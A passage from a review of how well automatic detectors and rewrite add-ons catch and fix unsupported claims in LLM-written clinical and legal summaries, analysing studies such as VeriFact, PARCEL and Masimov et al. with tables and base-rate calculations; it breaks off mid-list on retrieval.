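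Laban and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each collection of summaries, using examples that people had already labelled. A hospital that followed this approach would need to label some of its own summaries first. MiniCheck used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 so that its detector could work on new kinds of text without labelled examples.

Goswami and Kurra combine the scores of two NLI models with simple measures such as word overlap, then adjust the result to work as a probability, so about 70% of summaries that score 0.7 should contain a hallucination. Their detector can also skip the least certain cases. When it skipped about 11% of the summaries in their test, the share of its warnings that were correct rose from 71% to 80%. In a clinic, a person would have to check the skipped summaries.

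## How accurate are the detectors on medical and legal text?

Researchers developed most automatic detectors on news articles, and the detectors' scores match experts' judgments less well on other kinds of text. Ramprasad and colleagues ran four detectors on the summaries their experts had marked, 100 each for news, US legislative bills and medical articles. They calculated the rank correlation between each detector's scores and the share of sentences in each summary that the experts had found inconsistent with the source. A correlation of 1 means the detector and the experts rank the summaries in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

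| Detector | News | Bills | Medical articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

All four detectors' correlations fell by about half or more from news to bills. Disagreement between the experts may explain part of the drop, since the two attorneys agreed with each other less often than the other pairs did, and no detector can closely match inconsistent judgments.

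The medical correlations are harder to interpret because the experts found so few errors. Suppose that only 5 of the 100 medical summaries contained an error. A detector that scored those five below all the others would have found every error without a false alarm, but its rank correlation with the experts' ratings would be only about 0.38, because it would also rank the 95 clean summaries, which the experts rated equal. The measured correlations are lower still, but with 100 summaries a correlation of 0.09 can't be distinguished from zero. The medical results are therefore weak evidence that the detectors fail on medical text and no evidence that they work.

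### Planted and natural errors

Researchers can get around the shortage of errors by planting some. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, started with transcripts of medical consultations and their clinical notes. They had an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pick a number of facts from each note and rewrite the transcript to leave them out. Removing every mention of knee pain from a transcript, for example, makes "knee pain" in the note an unsupported claim. Medical scribes checked the 570 rewritten transcripts and corrected 428 lines.

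BN and colleagues, who work at Amazon, also collected natural errors. Four models wrote summaries of consultations, and clinical experts marked every statement that was a hallucination, an inference or a misunderstanding. For both collections, the researchers measured the correlation between a detector's output and the number of errors in each summary.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
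|---|---|---|
| FENICE, which combines claim splitting with an NLI model | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| LLM asked to count the unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| LLM comparing facts from the note with the whole transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| LLM comparing facts from the note with facts from the transcript | 0.43 | 0.36 |

FENICE was the best method for detecting planted errors but was close to useless on natural ones. BN and colleagues suggest that it responded to the large changes in the rewritten transcripts. Planted errors are also simpler, because the fact is missing from the transcript, whereas a natural error may be a misreading of something the patient did say. A hospital that tested products only on planted errors could easily choose the wrong product.

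The method in the last row performed best, and BN and colleagues conclude that it generalises well. But a correlation of 0.36 means that the detector's count accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the number of errors (0.36 squared), so it is still a poor guide to which summaries are bad. The LLM did better with a list of extracted facts than with the whole transcript. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a list loses context, and they think the shorter list made inconsistencies easier to spot.

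Detectors can also do poorly on news. In another study, on a well-known set of news summaries from older models, QuestEval had a correlation of 0.00 and the simpler SummaC 0.10, far below the figures Ramprasad and colleagues obtained for news. The two studies used different summaries and different kinds of correlation, but a good score on one set of news articles still doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

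### VeriFact

The most thorough test of a detector on hospital records is Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, a Stanford study that the journal NEJM AI published in December 2025. VeriFact checks a summary of a hospital stay against the patient's whole record, in four steps:

1. It splits the summary into statements, which can be either sentences or atomic claims.
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the results, which the researchers call facts, with the date and type of each note.
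3. For each statement, a search program finds up to 50 relevant facts. It can combine a search by meaning with a search by shared words, and a second model then reorders the results.
4. An LLM judge reads the statement and the facts and chooses "Supported", "Not Supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "Not Addressed" (absent from the record), with a reason.

VeriFact uses the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to write the atomic claims and to judge them. In one example, a summary said that a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection was given a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the claim "Not Supported".

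To measure accuracy, the researchers took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care database. Each had two summaries, one by the original doctor and one by Llama. The summaries yielded 13,290 statements, and three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each one without knowing who had written it. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The majority vote became the final label, and the 478 statements on which all three clinicians disagreed went to other doctors. The latest release of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), lists a slightly smaller total of 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from other judges, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

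For the summaries that Llama wrote, the preprint reports that VeriFact agreed with the final labels on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues took this to suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at checking text against a record, but there are several reasons to doubt that.

VeriFact reached 88.8% on atomic claims, about the same as the clinicians. The clinicians' figure for sentences was 84.7%.

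The two figures also measure agreement with different things. VeriFact's labels were compared with a majority vote, which cancels out many individual mistakes, while each clinician's labels were compared with those of another fallible clinician. Suppose two clinicians outvote a third. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), but two of the three clinicians match the majority (67%). When all three agree, both figures are 100%. If average agreement between pairs is *A*, the clinicians' average agreement with the final label is therefore about

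(1 + *A*)/2

with a negligible correction for the statements on which all three differed.

| Llama's summaries | VeriFact with final label | Clinicians with each other | Clinicians with final label, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% | About 92% |
| Atomic claims | 88.8% | 88.5% | About 94% |

By this measure, VeriFact does as well as the average clinician on sentences but worse on atomic claims. The measure slightly favours the clinicians because each one's vote helped decide the final label. If clinicians make mistakes independently and choose between only two labels, a clinician from outside the panel would match the majority on about 90% of sentences and 93% of claims. VeriFact would then be slightly ahead on sentences and still behind on claims.

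*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports that, for summaries of cancer research, individual experts agreed with each other only moderately about whether facts were faithful (kappa of 0.36 to 0.43), while a panel of LLMs agreed more closely with the experts as a panel (0.67). Comparing two panels removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so the higher figure doesn't show that LLMs understand the papers better than experts do.

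The 92.7% was also the best result from 72 combinations of settings, and Chung and colleagues chose that combination using the same 100 patients for whom they reported the result. This probably inflated the figure only slightly, since several other combinations passed 92%. The worst combination scored 61.7%, and the number of facts retrieved made the most difference. In one comparison with all other settings held fixed, agreement on atomic claims rose from 70.9% with five facts to 88.8% with 50.

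A more serious problem is that most statements in Llama's summaries were supported, so a program that approved everything would also have scored well. A useful detector has to find the unsupported statements, and the clinicians often disagreed about those. Among statements that at least one clinician had labelled "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. This partly reflects how the researchers selected the statements, since any two-to-one vote gives 33% agreement. But the published figures imply that all three clinicians chose "Not Supported" for fewer than one in ten of these 3,402 statements. For most of the errors VeriFact was supposed to find, at least one clinician chose a different label.

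Agreement was much lower for summaries written by doctors. VeriFact matched the final labels on at most 64.9% of atomic claims and 66.8% of sentences, while clinicians agreed with each other on 73.3% and 66.6%. The doctors had drawn on conversations and notes that are not in the database, and VeriFact often marked statements based on these "Not Supported" where the clinicians chose "Not Addressed". Merging the two labels raised agreement to about 79%. Chung and colleagues warn that accuracy could also fall if a doctor edits an AI draft and adds something from memory.

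VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, including old mistakes that have since been corrected, and it doesn't check for omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that a jury of LLMs can replicate experts' judgment of clinical summaries, but that jury checks whether key facts are present, so the result is evidence about detecting omissions rather than unsupported claims.

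### Splitting notes into claims

Accuracy also depends on how well a model splits the text into claims before they are checked. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) used several LLMs to split 2,168 clinical notes of four types from three hospital systems. This produced a dataset of 987,266 pairs of texts for testing entailment, or whether one text follows from the other. Clinicians reviewed some of the output. Google's Gemini produced highly relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 produced fewer facts and was inconsistent.

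A model that extracts fewer claims from a summary can make the summary look safer than it is, because the detector can't flag claims it doesn't receive. Extracting fewer claims also changes the denominator of the error rate.

Chung and colleagues also report a splitting error. One of Llama's summaries listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of heart or lung disease or of an infection around the eye. The splitter turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound can't detect. A judge would be right to reject the claim, but the splitter would have caused the error.

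The alternative is to check whole sentences, but 19.8% of the sentences in the doctors' summaries could not be judged true or false, mostly because they were fragments or too vague. The share for atomic claims was 0.4%.

### Checking by rules

Zeba and colleagues tested their rule-based checker on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries of MIMIC-III records and reported a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82.

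These look like excellent figures for a detector, but they describe how well the checker recognises supported claims. When it accepts a claim, it is right 89% of the time, and it accepts 82% of the claims that deserve it. A doctor who relies on its warnings needs the opposite figures. They follow from the counts in the paper:

| | Checker accepted | Checker flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,842 supported claims | 2,340 | 502 |
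| 944 unsupported claims | 288 | 656 |

The checker flagged 69% of unsupported claims (recall, 656 of 944), and 57% of its flags were correct (precision, 656 of 1,158). It wrongly flagged 18% of supported claims. Its overall accuracy was 79%, compared with 75% for accepting every claim.

Zeba and colleagues present the 79% as higher than the scores of all earlier systems, including 78.6% for one built on Anthropic's Claude 2. That difference is about half a percentage point, and the earlier models are several years old.

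Two other results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The counts imply about nine unsupported claims per summary, yet two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries to be clinically consistent with the record. The second result concerns the checker's rules. A claim has to pass every rule to be accepted, so removing a rule can't lower the share of supported claims the checker accepts. Yet Zeba and colleagues report that this share fell every time they removed a rule to test its contribution, for example from 0.82 to 0.66 without the rule for numbers. Their figures need replication before a hospital relies on them.

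### Claims about court decisions

Lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in brackets about what the case decided, such as "(holding that the statute requires written notice)". Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built a test called PARCEL around such notes. They used 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and had an LLM write 849 supported claims in this style, modelled on examples from real legal briefs. The LLM then altered each claim to produce 1,698 that the decision contradicts and 849 that it doesn't address. Seven models received the full text of the decision with one claim at a time and had to label the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.

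Accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models did well on contradictions and less well on additions.

| How the claim was altered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A relevant precedent added that the decision never cites | 72% |
| An argument added that the court supposedly declined to address | 80% |
| A plausible procedural detail added, such as the length of a sentence | 81% |
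| The majority's view attributed to a dissenting judge, or the reverse | 86% |
| A name swapped for another in the same decision | 91% |
| The outcome reversed | 96% |
| A condition changed, such as "if" to "regardless of" | 97% |

On average, the models accepted 15.4% of the additions as supported, but only 4.3% of the contradictions. Llama 3.3 accepted almost half the additions, and without it the average would be 9.9%. Even then, invented precedents remain the hardest category, at about 83% accuracy, and they are among the most damaging errors a legal summary can contain.

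Some of the apparent mistakes are debatable. One claim described a case as an appeal against a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cites only the statute number, section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. The test labels the claim as not found, but most models accepted it. Demir and Canbaz count this as a failure because the models used outside knowledge of the law. A lawyer who allows obvious inferences would also accept the claim.

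Current models look better on PARCEL than in the medical studies, but PARCEL probably overstates how well they would do in practice. All its errors are planted, and BN and colleagues found that in medicine, success on planted errors did not predict success on natural ones well. Three quarters of PARCEL's claims are unsupported by design, whereas most claims in a real summary are supported. Each claim is also a single note about a single decision, not part of a long summary.

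### When errors are rare

How useful a detector appears depends heavily on the share of unsupported claims in the test. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in their clinical notes. If a similar share of claims is unsupported, or 15 in every 1,000, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate will catch 12 of the 15 but also flag about 98 of the 985 supported claims. About one in nine of its flags will be correct.

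In general, if *b* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, so precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Even with perfect recall, only 15 of the detector's 113 flags (about 13%) would be correct. Its overall accuracy of about 90% hides this problem, and a program that never flagged anything would score higher, at about 98.5%.

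The same detector would have much higher precision in most published tests. If a quarter of claims were unsupported, as in Zeba and colleagues' data, its precision would be 73%. If three quarters were unsupported, as in PARCEL, it would be 96%. A precision figure is therefore uninformative unless the study also reports how common errors were.

The next table keeps recall at 80% and changes only the false-alarm rate.

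| False-alarm rate | Correct flags per 1,000 claims | False flags per 1,000 claims | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| 5% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 2% | 12 | 20 | 38% |
| 1.2% | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| 0.3% | 12 | 3 | 80% |

For a consultation note of 29 sentences, a false-alarm rate of 10% means about three false warnings per note, and a correct one in roughly every third note. At 1.2%, false warnings would also appear only about once in three notes, so half of all warnings would be right. A rate of around 1% therefore seems a sensible target for notes like these. If a doctor cares only about major hallucinations, which were 0.65% of sentences, the rate would have to be about 0.5% for half the warnings to be right. The rate can be higher where errors are more common. If 3% of claims were unsupported, it could reach about 2.5% with half the warnings still right.

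The right target also depends on how long it takes to check a flag. It might be acceptable for only one flag in three to be correct if the tool shows the relevant line of the record and the doctor can dismiss a false alarm in seconds.

The rule-based checker falls far short of all these targets. If 15 claims in 1,000 were unsupported, its false-alarm rate of 18% and recall of 69% would mean that only about one flag in 18 was right. The seven models in PARCEL wrongly flagged 2.2% of supported claims on average and caught about 92% of unsupported ones, so about two in five of their flags would be right. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, wrongly flagged no more than 0.5% of supported claims, so at least about three in four of its flags would be right. It would be a useful detector if those rates held for natural errors in real summaries.

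Combining detectors might reduce false alarms further. If a second detector with the same 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate rechecked every claim the first had flagged, and the two made mistakes independently, about 10 correct and 10 false flags would remain per 1,000 claims. But detectors tend to make mistakes on the same difficult claims, so the gain would be smaller. Demir and Canbaz's results are somewhat encouraging, because only 8 of their 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models, though 290 were misjudged by at least three.

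## Does checking and rewriting a finished summary reduce unsupported claims?

In most of the add-ons discussed here, a language model rewrites the passages that a detector has flagged. The model may also wrongly change a claim that was already correct, especially if the detector raises many false alarms.

### What a fair test needs

Testing whether an add-on reduces unsupported claims requires comparing the same summaries before and after it checks and rewrites them. Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief included no such comparison. Zeba and colleagues' checker can't be used to show a reduction either, because it labels claims without correcting them.

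The test also needs a control in which the model revises its draft without the detector's flags. Rereading the source may itself help or hurt, and without this control that effect can't be separated from the detector's. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) cites tests on reasoning tasks in which another attempt without outside feedback preserved errors or introduced new ones. It recommends measuring corrections and new errors separately.

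The score for a rewritten summary should come from a person or tool other than the detector that guided the rewriting. If that detector misses a wrong metformin dose, the rewriter leaves the dose alone and the detector scores the revised summary as clean. If it flags "emesis" where the patient said "vomiting", the rewriter changes the word and the score improves, although nothing was wrong. An add-on that keeps rewriting until its own detector flags nothing will always score well on that detector. The best scorers are clinicians who don't know which version they are reading.

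Finally, the test must count omissions and new errors, and must include some drafts that had no errors before checking. Otherwise an add-on that deletes every doubtful sentence would score best, and the test would not show how add-ons change error-free drafts. None of the studies below meets all these conditions.

### Clinicians' counts before and after revision

Seethakantha and colleagues came closest. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into a summary for the patient, the same task that Hegselmann and colleagues used. A detector then tagged doubtful passages in the draft. The same model received the source and the tagged draft, with instructions to remove or correct anything unsupported and keep whatever was accurate. The cycle repeated until the detector found nothing more or the process reached the maximum number of rounds.

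The researchers tried two detectors, MedCAT (the program that matches medical concepts) and an LLM with a prompt called MedAlign, which lists the same types of error that the clinicians later counted. Two clinicians marked each summary independently, without knowing which method had produced it, and the team resolved their disagreements.

| How the model produced the summary | Hallucinations | Unsupported additions | Contradictions of the source |
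|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 29 | 21 | 8 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Revision guided by MedCAT | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Revision guided by the LLM detector | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Training on detector-guided revisions | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 50 | 7 |

The paper's main result for revision is a 24% reduction in hallucinations, from 29 to 22. Revision without a detector left 31 hallucinations, which is a better baseline for measuring what the detectors contributed. Compared with that baseline, revision with the LLM detector left 29% fewer hallucinations, and revision with MedCAT left 19% fewer.

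When Llama revised its drafts without a detector, contradictions fell from eight to two but additions rose from 21 to 29, opposite changes that the totals don't show. Unsupported statements about medication rose from one to six. The revision prompt may have caused these increases, because it included an instruction to add important information missing from the draft, including medications. Revision with MedCAT shows a milder form of the same pattern, with seven fewer contradictions than the original drafts and three more additions. MedCAT matches concepts, which can't detect most contradictions, so the model probably fixed them by rereading the draft rather than by using MedCAT's flags. Only revision with the LLM detector reduced both contradictions and additions below their levels in the original drafts.

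The lowest count, 15, came from training Llama itself rather than using an add-on. The researchers paired each draft with its revised version and trained Llama to prefer the revision. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected text. The trained model writes a summary in a single pass, with no checker afterwards. Its additions fell from 21 to seven, but it contradicted the source eight times, the same as before training. Hegselmann and colleagues saw something similar when they cleaned their training examples, as their model added less but misread the source just as much.

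The paper doesn't report how many summaries these counts cover, but it may be 20. The test set it names contains 20 hospital stays, and the clinicians' average quality ratings are all, after rounding, multiples of 0.025, as they would be with 40 ratings (two for each of 20 summaries). If so, the original drafts averaged 1.45 hallucinations each, and summaries from the model fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries averaged 2.85. Hegselmann and colleagues found an average of 2.86 in summaries that doctors had written.

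With only 20 summaries, the difference between counts of 29 and 22 could be due to chance. If errors occurred at random, that difference of 7 would have a standard error of about √(29 + 22), which is also about 7. But errors tend to cluster in particular summaries, which makes the standard error larger. In Hegselmann and colleagues' data, the variance of the Llama 2 counts was a little over twice the mean, and a similar spread here would raise the standard error to about 11.

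| Change from the original 29 | Difference | Standard error, random errors | Standard error, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 22, revision with the LLM detector | 7 fewer | 7 | 11 |
| To 15, training on revisions | 14 fewer | 7 | 10 |
| To 57, fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 28 more | 9 | 14 |

The increase after fine-tuning is therefore fairly convincing and the benefit of training on revisions is plausible, but the apparent benefit of detector-guided revision could be due to chance. All versions summarised the same hospital stays, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but it would need the count for each summary. Seethakantha and colleagues also label the versions in their main table "best", which suggests that they chose them from several. If they chose them using these same summaries, the reported reductions are somewhat exaggerated.

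Nobody counted omissions. The nearest substitute is the clinicians' rating of relevance, which rose from 3.23 for the original drafts to 3.95 after revision with the LLM detector and 4.20 after revision without a detector. Revision seems to have made the summaries more useful, though acting on the detector's flags may have reduced that gain. We can't tell from a relevance score whether the revised summaries kept every correct fact in the drafts.

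The researchers repeated the training, but not the revision add-on, with two smaller models, and a single clinician counted the hallucinations. After training, the count fell from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma 3 4B. With only a prompt, Gemma made as few errors as the larger Llama did after training. A hospital choosing between adding a checker and switching models would want to try switching first.

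### Drafts picked for their errors

The system from Piya and Beheshti produced a much larger improvement in human ratings. It first shortens the source to the sentences that a language model's attention marks as most important, and a model drafts a summary from them. A detector then flags a summary sentence if an LLM judges that the source doesn't explicitly support it, or if too little of the drafting model's attention went to the source, rather than to the summary so far, while it wrote the sentence. Flagging on either signal catches more errors than requiring both, but it also raises more false alarms.

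The rewriter works from the shortened source, so if the filter has dropped the line with the correct dose, the rewriter can delete a wrong dose but cannot correct it. The process also stops when a rewrite produces no new flags, even if old ones remain.

In an online survey, 23 people compared the draft and revised summaries of three clinical notes and rated the severity of hallucinations from 1 (none) to 5 (severe).

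| Clinical note | Draft | Revised summary |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 3.74 | 1.91 |
| Heart and lung | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Cancer | 4.13 | 1.96 |

Between 78% and 91% of the raters correctly picked the draft as the worse of the two. The raters were not mainly clinicians. Four had a basic medical degree, and another four had doctorates, including both PhDs and MDs.

The ratings leave little doubt that these three summaries improved, but 23 opinions about three pairs can't establish how the system performs on other notes, however small the p-values. Every draft in the survey contained hallucinations, so the comparison can't show whether the system harms summaries that have none. Choosing drafts for their errors also favours the add-on, because a fresh, unchecked draft from the same model would probably have been better. The survey didn't include fresh drafts as a control.

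A broader evaluation by Piya and Beheshti found a much smaller improvement. A Llama model scored summaries from two datasets on the same kind of scale. The average hallucination score for hospital notes was 2.11 for the plain summariser and 1.88 for the full system. For consultation notes, it was 2.20 and 2.08. These gaps are 0.23 and 0.12 points, compared with about 1.9 in the survey. Part of the discrepancy may come from the judge, but the choice of drafts is an obvious possible cause. For consultations, the spread of the scores (standard deviation) also roughly doubled, from 0.51 to 1.08, so revision may have improved some of those summaries while making others worse.

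It isn't clear which part of the system was responsible for the improvement, because when the researchers tested it with parts removed, they reported only overlap with reference summaries and no hallucination scores. Strangely, adding the "supervisor" nearly doubled ROUGE-L for hospital notes, from 11.4 to 21.6, even though it only decides when to stop revising and never changes the text.

### Swapping names and numbers

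Deroy and colleagues tried correcting summaries of court judgments with a program that replaces each name or number not found in the judgment with the most similar one that is, exchanging numbers only for numbers. The program measures similarity with BERT, as BERTScore does, but no language model rewrites the summary.

In ChatGPT's summaries, the share of names that also occur in the judgment rose from 90.1% to 92.9% for Indian judgments and from 90.0% to 95.7% for UK judgments. These gains are very weak evidence of better accuracy, because the method replaces names that don't occur in the judgment with names that do, whether or not they are correct. Since this raises the share automatically, it is surprising that it did not reach 100%.

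For example, in a summary of a dispute over a flat, the method corrected a demand for 26,500 rupees to 29,500. Another sentence said that "the Honorable Chandrasekhar A. Lama of India" entered a final judgment on February 1, 2020. The method replaced the invented judge with the real one, N. Chandrasekhara Aiyar, but left the date, which is decades after Aiyar sat on the court. The sentence is still false, and the error is now harder to catch because the odd name that might have alerted a reader is gone.

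The same could happen to a dose in the invented note about metformin and gliclazide. The program might replace a wrong metformin dose of 850 mg with gliclazide's 80 mg, and a check for matching numbers would pass it. The program would also replace a correct daily total of 1,000 mg, because that number isn't in the note.

Some of the swaps were probably right, because overlap with the experts' summaries rose slightly, which the swapping method does not guarantee. ChatGPT's ROUGE-L score for Indian judgments, for example, went from 0.214 to 0.230. But Deroy and colleagues did not have anyone count the errors before and after the swaps, and they accept that the method can't correct every hallucination.

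### Evidence from legal and medical answers

Studies of chatbots and question answering have tested language models as rewriters more directly. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a chatbot for Indian consumer law built on Llama 3.1 8B. One version split each reply into claims, checked them against the retrieved legal text and wrote a new reply. Another simply asked the model to critique and edit its reply. A second language model played the customer in 30 conversations with each version.

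| Chatbot | Hallucinations per reply | Conversations with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0.82 | 18 of 30 |
| Claim checker | 0.59 | 15 of 30 |
| General editor | 0.45 | 17 of 30 |

The editor nearly halved the number of hallucinations per reply, but it produced only one more conversation free of hallucinations than using no checker. The claim checker did slightly better on this second measure, which is the one that matters to a customer, but differences of one to three conversations in 30 are well within chance.

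The hallucination count is unreliable. The researchers scored the chatbots with their own LLM detector, and when people reviewed its flags on an earlier set of chats, only about 55% were correct. An editor could therefore appear to remove hallucinations by cutting phrases that the detector wrongly flags. Each chatbot version also had separate conversations, so the study did not compare the same replies before and after correction.

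In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) took the rarer approach of following individual claims through the correction process. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1 mini rejected, in up to three rounds. The researchers ran the process 12 times per question, with different search settings, and audited all 606 claims rejected in the first round. A physician confirmed the real errors.

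Only 284 of the 606 rejected claims (47%) were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the rest followed another source or a different version of a guideline. Many of the rejected claims were repeats, and grouping them left 59 distinct errors and 75 distinct claims that the checker had rejected by mistake.

| What happened to the claim | Real errors | Correct claims flagged by mistake |
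|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Became weaker and easier to defend | 8 | 17 |
| Became a new error | 4 | 15 |
| Stayed unchanged, or still flagged at the end | 7 | 20 |
| Varied between runs | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **59** | **75** |

The rewriter cleanly repaired 64% of the real errors and turned 20% of the wrongly flagged claims into errors. It weakened another 17 correct claims, which would not show up in a count of unsupported claims. Masimov and colleagues explain the damage well. The rewriter was told to fix something, so it changes a wrongly flagged claim even though there is no error that the evidence could help it correct.

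They still found a large net benefit, which they describe as a reduction by roughly an order of magnitude, from 284 wrong claims to 32 answers that contain an error. That comparison mixes claims with answers. The number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, or by 83%, and the rewriting step had introduced 17 of those 49.

The 83% reduction covers only errors that the checker detected, since the final count consists of claims it was still rejecting at the end. The physician blindly reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted and found five errors. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. If the rewriter did not change those claims, total errors fell from roughly 740 to 500, a reduction of about a third. Given the range for missed errors, the reduction could be anywhere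 from about a fifth to three fifths.

The model wrote these answers from memory, with no document to summarise, and the guidelines contain many numerical thresholds. A rewriter working from a short clinical note may do less damage. But whether an add-on helps depends on how much damage it does, and none of the summary studies above measured that.

### The break-even point

The detector in the earlier example, with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, caught 12 of the 15 unsupported claims among 1,000 and wrongly flagged about 98 supported ones. Suppose that the rewriter repairs 80% of the 12, or 9.6 on average, and damages a share *d* of the claims flagged by mistake. The number of unsupported claims left is then

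15 − 9.6 + 98.5 × *d*

The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation with a false-alarm rate of 2%, which gives about 20 false alarms.

| Wrongly flagged claims that the rewriter damages | Unsupported claims left, 10% false alarms | Unsupported claims left, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 15.3 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 25.1 | 9.3 |

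With the noisier detector, which is the same in every row, the add-on still halves the number of errors when damage is 2%. At 10% damage, the summaries are no better than the originals, and at 20% they contain two thirds more errors than the originals.

More generally, if *P* is the detector's precision and *q* the share of caught errors that the rewriter repairs, rewriting breaks even when

*d* = *q* × *P* / (1 − *P*)

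In the example, about one flag in nine is right, so the break-even point is 9.7%. Masimov and colleagues' rewriter had *q* = 0.64 and *d* = 0.20. At those rates, rewriting helps only if at least about one flag in four is right, and nearly half of their checker's flags were. With the example's noisy detector, the same rewriter would increase the number of unsupported claims from 15 to about 27. With the average detector in Demir and Canbaz's test of claims about court decisions, it would reduce the number to between 10 and 11. The 20% figure for *d* comes from only 75 claims, so the true rate could easily be 13% or 30%.

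The number of errors in the drafts matters just as much. If 100 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the noisy detector would catch 80 and the rewriter in the example would repair 64. The detector would also flag 90 supported claims, and the rewriter would damage 10% of those, adding nine errors. That would leave 45 errors, less than half the original number, even though the same add-on achieves nothing on good drafts. Tests on error-filled drafts, like Piya and Beheshti's survey, therefore make rewriting look more effective than it would be in a clinic with an accurate summariser. As summarisers improve, a given add-on becomes less useful and may start to do harm.

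Deleting every flagged claim avoids the risk of new errors and would leave only three of the original 15 unsupported claims. It would also remove 98 correct claims, a tenth of the total correct. Major omissions already outnumbered major hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' notes, so deleting that much correct content would do a clinical note more harm than good. The formula also treats all errors as equal, but a rewriter that fixes four harmless details and garbles one dose has made the summary more dangerous.

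### Fewer and safer edits

Rewriting a claim only when two checkers reject it can limit the damage. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck every claim that GPT-4.1 mini had rejected. GPT-5.4 also rejected 234 of the 284 real errors, but only 113 of the 235 claims that the guidelines supported. Requiring both models to reject a claim would have raised the share of correct flags from 47% to 61%, but it would have missed 50 more errors. It would also have prevented 20 of the 44 rewrites that made a claim wrong. However, GPT-5.4 had written the original answers, so it may overlook its own errors.

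Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, tested a cautious correction system on 100 news summaries, 57 of them with a planted error. Two language models compared each claim with the article, Wikipedia and web search results. A third changed as few words as possible, and only where the average of the two models' contradiction scores passed a threshold. The system left all 43 faithful summaries unchanged, but it also left most of the errors. The clinical studies did not test whether correction harms faithful summaries. Average factuality, as scored by an LLM, rose from 81 to 82 out of 100 across all summaries, and from 67 to 69 for the faulty ones. When the researchers used a Llama model to plan and write the corrections, it made no edits.

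Human raters saw a bigger improvement in a sample of 50 summaries, where the average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. That increase is hard to explain with so few edits. An automatic entailment score for the 57 faulty summaries rose by an average of four points, about what three complete repairs would produce. Even if all three repaired summaries were in the sample and each went from the lowest rating to the highest, the average rating would have risen by only 0.24, not 0.36.

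## Does retrieval reduce unsupported claims?

Retrieval usually gives the summariser extra text before it writes, while checkers and rewriters work on a finished draft. Retrieval can also help a detector, as in VeriFact. In the few studies of summaries, the benefits of retrieval have been small or hard to measure. It has reduced errors much more in a task where the model would otherwise answer from memory.

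### Searching inside and outside the source

Searching inside the source document helps when the document is too long for the model to read at once. A long hospital stay can produce hundreds of notes, and *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025) reports that their combined text easily exceeds what a language model can take in. A typical system works in four steps:

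1. A program cuts the record into chunks of a few hundred words.
2. A language model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
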